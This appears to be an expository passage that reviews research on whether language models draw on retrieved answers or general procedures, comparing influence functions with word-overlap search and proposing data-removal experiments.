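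In *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior*, Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues (2026) ranked 100,000 documents for 100 prompts using both BM25, which scores word overlap, and EK-FAC influence functions. They tested six open models. For OLMo2-1B, the two methods shared 11% of their top 100 documents, compared with 0.1% for unrelated rankings. Agreement ranged from almost complete to none, depending on the prompt. Word overlap therefore explains some influence rankings well, so it needs checking for each prompt. However, BM25 can't detect a shared layout, and low overlap doesn't show that the model used a general method.

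Look-alike documents provide a stricter test. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) trained nine language models on invented encyclopedia articles and wrote matching articles that kept the topic but left out the facts needed for the answer. The best ordinary search method ranked the right source in its top ten 37.3% of the time, and a ranking model built for the task did so 52.2% of the time. These results measure how well each method finds the source, not the source's influence on the model, but the same articles could show whether an influence score responds to the answer or only to the topic.

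Ruis and colleagues also considered the opposite explanation, that the models rely for reasoning on rare documents that the sample missed by chance. They think this unlikely, because the top documents were clearly relevant and the correlations were strong. It is especially implausible for arithmetic with small numbers. A more serious alternative is that the models have memorised very common calculations and apply a procedure only to the rest. Influence scores can't easily distinguish this from a general method, because in both cases each document has very little influence.

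Removing whole groups of documents could show whether they supply answers or methods. When Ruis and colleagues ran a retraining check, removing the most influential documents lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy more than removing random ones. But the check used fine-tuning data and tested only whether the influence scores identify useful documents. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) also studied fine-tuning and found that difficult mathematics examples and easy programming examples improved reasoning across both domains. This suggests that something transfers between them, though what transfers might include a shared style of writing out steps.

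The most direct experiment for slopes would be to train one model without any document that explains how to calculate them, and another without the documents that contain the answers to the test questions. If the original model learned a general method from the explanations, only the model trained without the explanations should do much worse on new pairs of points. Dai and colleagues have shown that such experiments are possible for grammar in small models.
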